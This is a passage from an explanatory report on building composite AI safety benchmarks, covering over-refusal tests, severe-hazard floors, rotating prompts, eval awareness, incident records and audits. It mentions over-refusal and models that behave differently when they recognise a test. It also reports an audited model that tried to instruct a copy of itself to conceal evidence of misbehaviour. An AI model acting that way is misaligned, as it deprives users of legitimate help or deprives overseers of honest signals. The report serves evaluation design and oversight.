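| Refusing too much | All refusal tests up, harmless requests down | Opposing tests with enough weight |
| Training on test items | One, or those from the same source | Hidden or rotating items |
| Training on descriptions of tests | Potentially all | Evidence from real use |
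| Cheating during a test | Those with something to exploit | Inspection of how the model got its answers |
| Choosing what to publish | One, or all slightly | A ban on withholding scores |
| Behaving differently when tested | Potentially all | Realistic tests and evidence from real use |

### Opposing tests and grouping

Two tests oppose each other when a crude way of raising the score on one lowers the score on the other. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) lists five benchmarks that can oppose a refusal test: XSTest, OKTest, PHTest, OR-Bench and FalseReject. Al Hasan and Biswas's figures for Airavata show why a refusal test needs an opposing test, since Airavata would seem cautious if judged only by its refusals.

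Opposing tests work better if the builder scores them jointly. The joint score in NESSiE, from Solanke's catalogue, counts only pairs in which the model correctly withholds information in one case and provides it in the other. A model that always refuses would average 50 per cent across the two tests but get zero on the joint score. One that refuses at random half the time would also average 50 per cent but get about 25 per cent jointly.

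The drawback is that the builder must decide how much helpfulness is worth a given amount of safety, and reasonable users will disagree. The existing benchmarks also judge each prompt separately. A model might answer a question and then refuse a paraphrase of it, and an overall refusal rate doesn't show how often this happens.

Grouping prevents several versions of one test from outweighing the opposite test. The best evidence for grouping comes from Deniz and colleagues, who compared a ranking based on nine existing safety tests with one based on newly written harmful prompts. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. The result was −0.016, so the rankings agreed on about 49 per cent of pairs, no better than chance.

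Seven of the nine tests measured whether models refused harmful requests. The other two measured whether their output contained harmful language, and scores on these two correlated negatively with results on the new prompts. Using only the seven refusal tests raised τ to 0.670, or agreement on about 84 per cent of pairs. Some of that improvement is unsurprising, because the new prompts also tested refusal. The result is a good reason to group the two kinds of test separately, but it doesn't show that the harmful-language tests are useless.

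Grouping also makes a test that is alone in its group more attractive to manipulate. In the example with P to S, raising the harmless-request score by one standard deviation adds 0.25 to the composite without grouping and 0.50 with it. The same rise on one refusal test adds only 0.17 with grouping. A developer who wanted to train on one test would now choose the harmless requests, so each group should contain at least two tests from different sources.

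### Floors for severe hazards

In an averaged safety score, a high score for politeness can compensate for a low score on refusing to help someone make a weapon. A floor prevents this by requiring a minimum result on each severe hazard before the model receives an overall score. Solanke also found benchmarks that rank models on the most important criterion first and use the others only to break ties, which allows even less compensation.

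The case for floors is stronger when harms differ greatly in severity. Yu and colleagues recommend treating risk as severity multiplied by likelihood. They calculate that, given how often people make each kind of request, two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in the risk they pose in use.

But a model can pass a floor by chance. Suppose a model must give at least 99 safe replies to 100 prompts about biological weapons. A model with a true rate of 97 per cent would pass about 19 per cent of the time. If its developer tested five variants with that same rate, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about two in three. With 1,000 prompts and a minimum of 990 safe replies, a single variant would almost never pass, but experts would have to write and check ten times as many prompts.

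A floor also encourages people to focus on meeting the threshold. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes how some English hospitals responded to a target for emergency department waiting times by cancelling scheduled operations to free up staff, and some by keeping patients waiting in queues of ambulances. A developer might similarly train a model just enough to pass each floor and neglect hazards that have none. The builder should therefore reserve floors for harms that good behaviour elsewhere could not excuse.

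### Hidden and rotating items

Keeping prompts confidential, as AILuminate does for its official grades, makes it harder, but not impossible, to train on them, because a developer can record the prompts that testers send to a model on its own servers. Singh and colleagues point out that companies serving their own models on Chatbot Arena could collect every prompt those models received.

Rotation replaces the prompts before this matters much. Deniz and colleagues automated the process:

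1. A language model writes harmful prompts based on documented AI incidents.
2. Automatic checks reject prompts that are off the subject, lack a verifiable correct response or are poorly written.
3. A panel of small models tries the prompts, and the results guide the next round of writing.
4. A selection program chooses prompts that are difficult, differ from each other and from older tests, and above all separate models well.

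In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of safe responses to the new prompts fell from 93.8 per cent for the smallest model to 85.5 per cent for the largest. On the old tests, the gap was only 1.1 points. This doesn't establish that the largest model had trained on the old tests, because they were nearly saturated, which would also narrow the gap. The selection of new prompts favours those on which models disagree, which probably makes the gap larger than users would notice.

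New items can still resemble old ones. People write new prompts for Chatbot Arena every day, yet 7.3 per cent of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Rotating items also makes scores from different dates hard to compare, unless the builder reruns older models or keeps some items in common. Someone also has to maintain the test, and Solanke classes the Hugging Face datasets of 96 of the 195 catalogued benchmarks as stale.

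Keeping prompts secret or rotating them doesn't help if a new prompt is obviously a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds measures to make automatically generated test scenarios more realistic. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* suggests that realistic detail may not be enough, because models' recognition of a test depended more on whether the task was plausible. Realism is also hard to verify. Most models in that study almost never mentioned being tested, so the rarity of such remarks doesn't prove that a model believed the scenario was real. Suppressing the model's internal signal that it is being tested, as Anthropic did, is a stronger check, but it requires access to the model's internals that most outside testers don't have.

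### Evidence from outside the tests

A composite made only of benchmarks shares whatever errors come from testing. Incident records and outside audits come from different processes, so a developer would need separate actions to distort them. Thomas and Uminsky argue that it is much harder to game several metrics at once. They rely mainly on a management article, not an experiment, and the journal cases show that the claim fails when one action moves all the metrics. It is more plausible when the metrics come from independent sources. In the English hospitals, official figures showed that 90 per cent of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients surveyed said they had been.

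An incident record shows what happened in real use, where a model is less likely to behave as if it were being tested. But the number of recorded incidents depends on how many people use the model and how carefully anyone looks for incidents. If model A has 20 recorded incidents in 100 million conversations and model B has 5 in 10 million, B's rate is 2.5 times as high. A company that investigates and discloses its incidents will also look worse than one that doesn't, so a composite that simply subtracts points for incidents would reward companies for not disclosing them. Unless every company has the same duty to report, it is better to use incident records to check the composite than to include them in it.

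An audit can take account of behaviour that no set of published prompts would reveal. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided access to the model's full reasoning and to a version without the usual safeguards, and shared information about internal incidents. In some of these incidents, the model had tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

It also shows how an audit can limit the auditor's independence. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. It cautions readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

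Turning such a report into an indicator is also difficult. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and disclosed its model's misbehaviour, and said it might worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. If it had, scoring audits by the number of problems found would give the more worrying model the better score.

### Publishing the components

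Publishing the components beside the score is the easiest defence, and it would expose S at once. It also reveals weaknesses that no overall figure shows. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Airavata gave unsafe answers to 8.99 per cent of prompts attacking people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group in any model they tested. Thomas and Uminsky advise against combining metrics into one score at all. That avoids arguments about weights, but someone who has to choose between eight models will still combine the figures somehow, probably with less care than went into a published rule.

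The builder should also list how many variants each developer tested, so that readers can see selective publication. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every submitted result permanently and limiting each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. An organiser can enforce the limit only on tests that developers cannot run themselves, because a developer can try a hundred variants privately on a public benchmark and submit one.

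If the builder publishes every prompt and reply, outsiders can check the judging, but developers can train on the prompts. As a compromise, the builder can publish results for each group and hazard, with uncertainty intervals, and let an independent auditor inspect the confidential prompts. When the builder retires a set of prompts, it can release them with all the replies, so anyone can check the old scores without weakening the current test.
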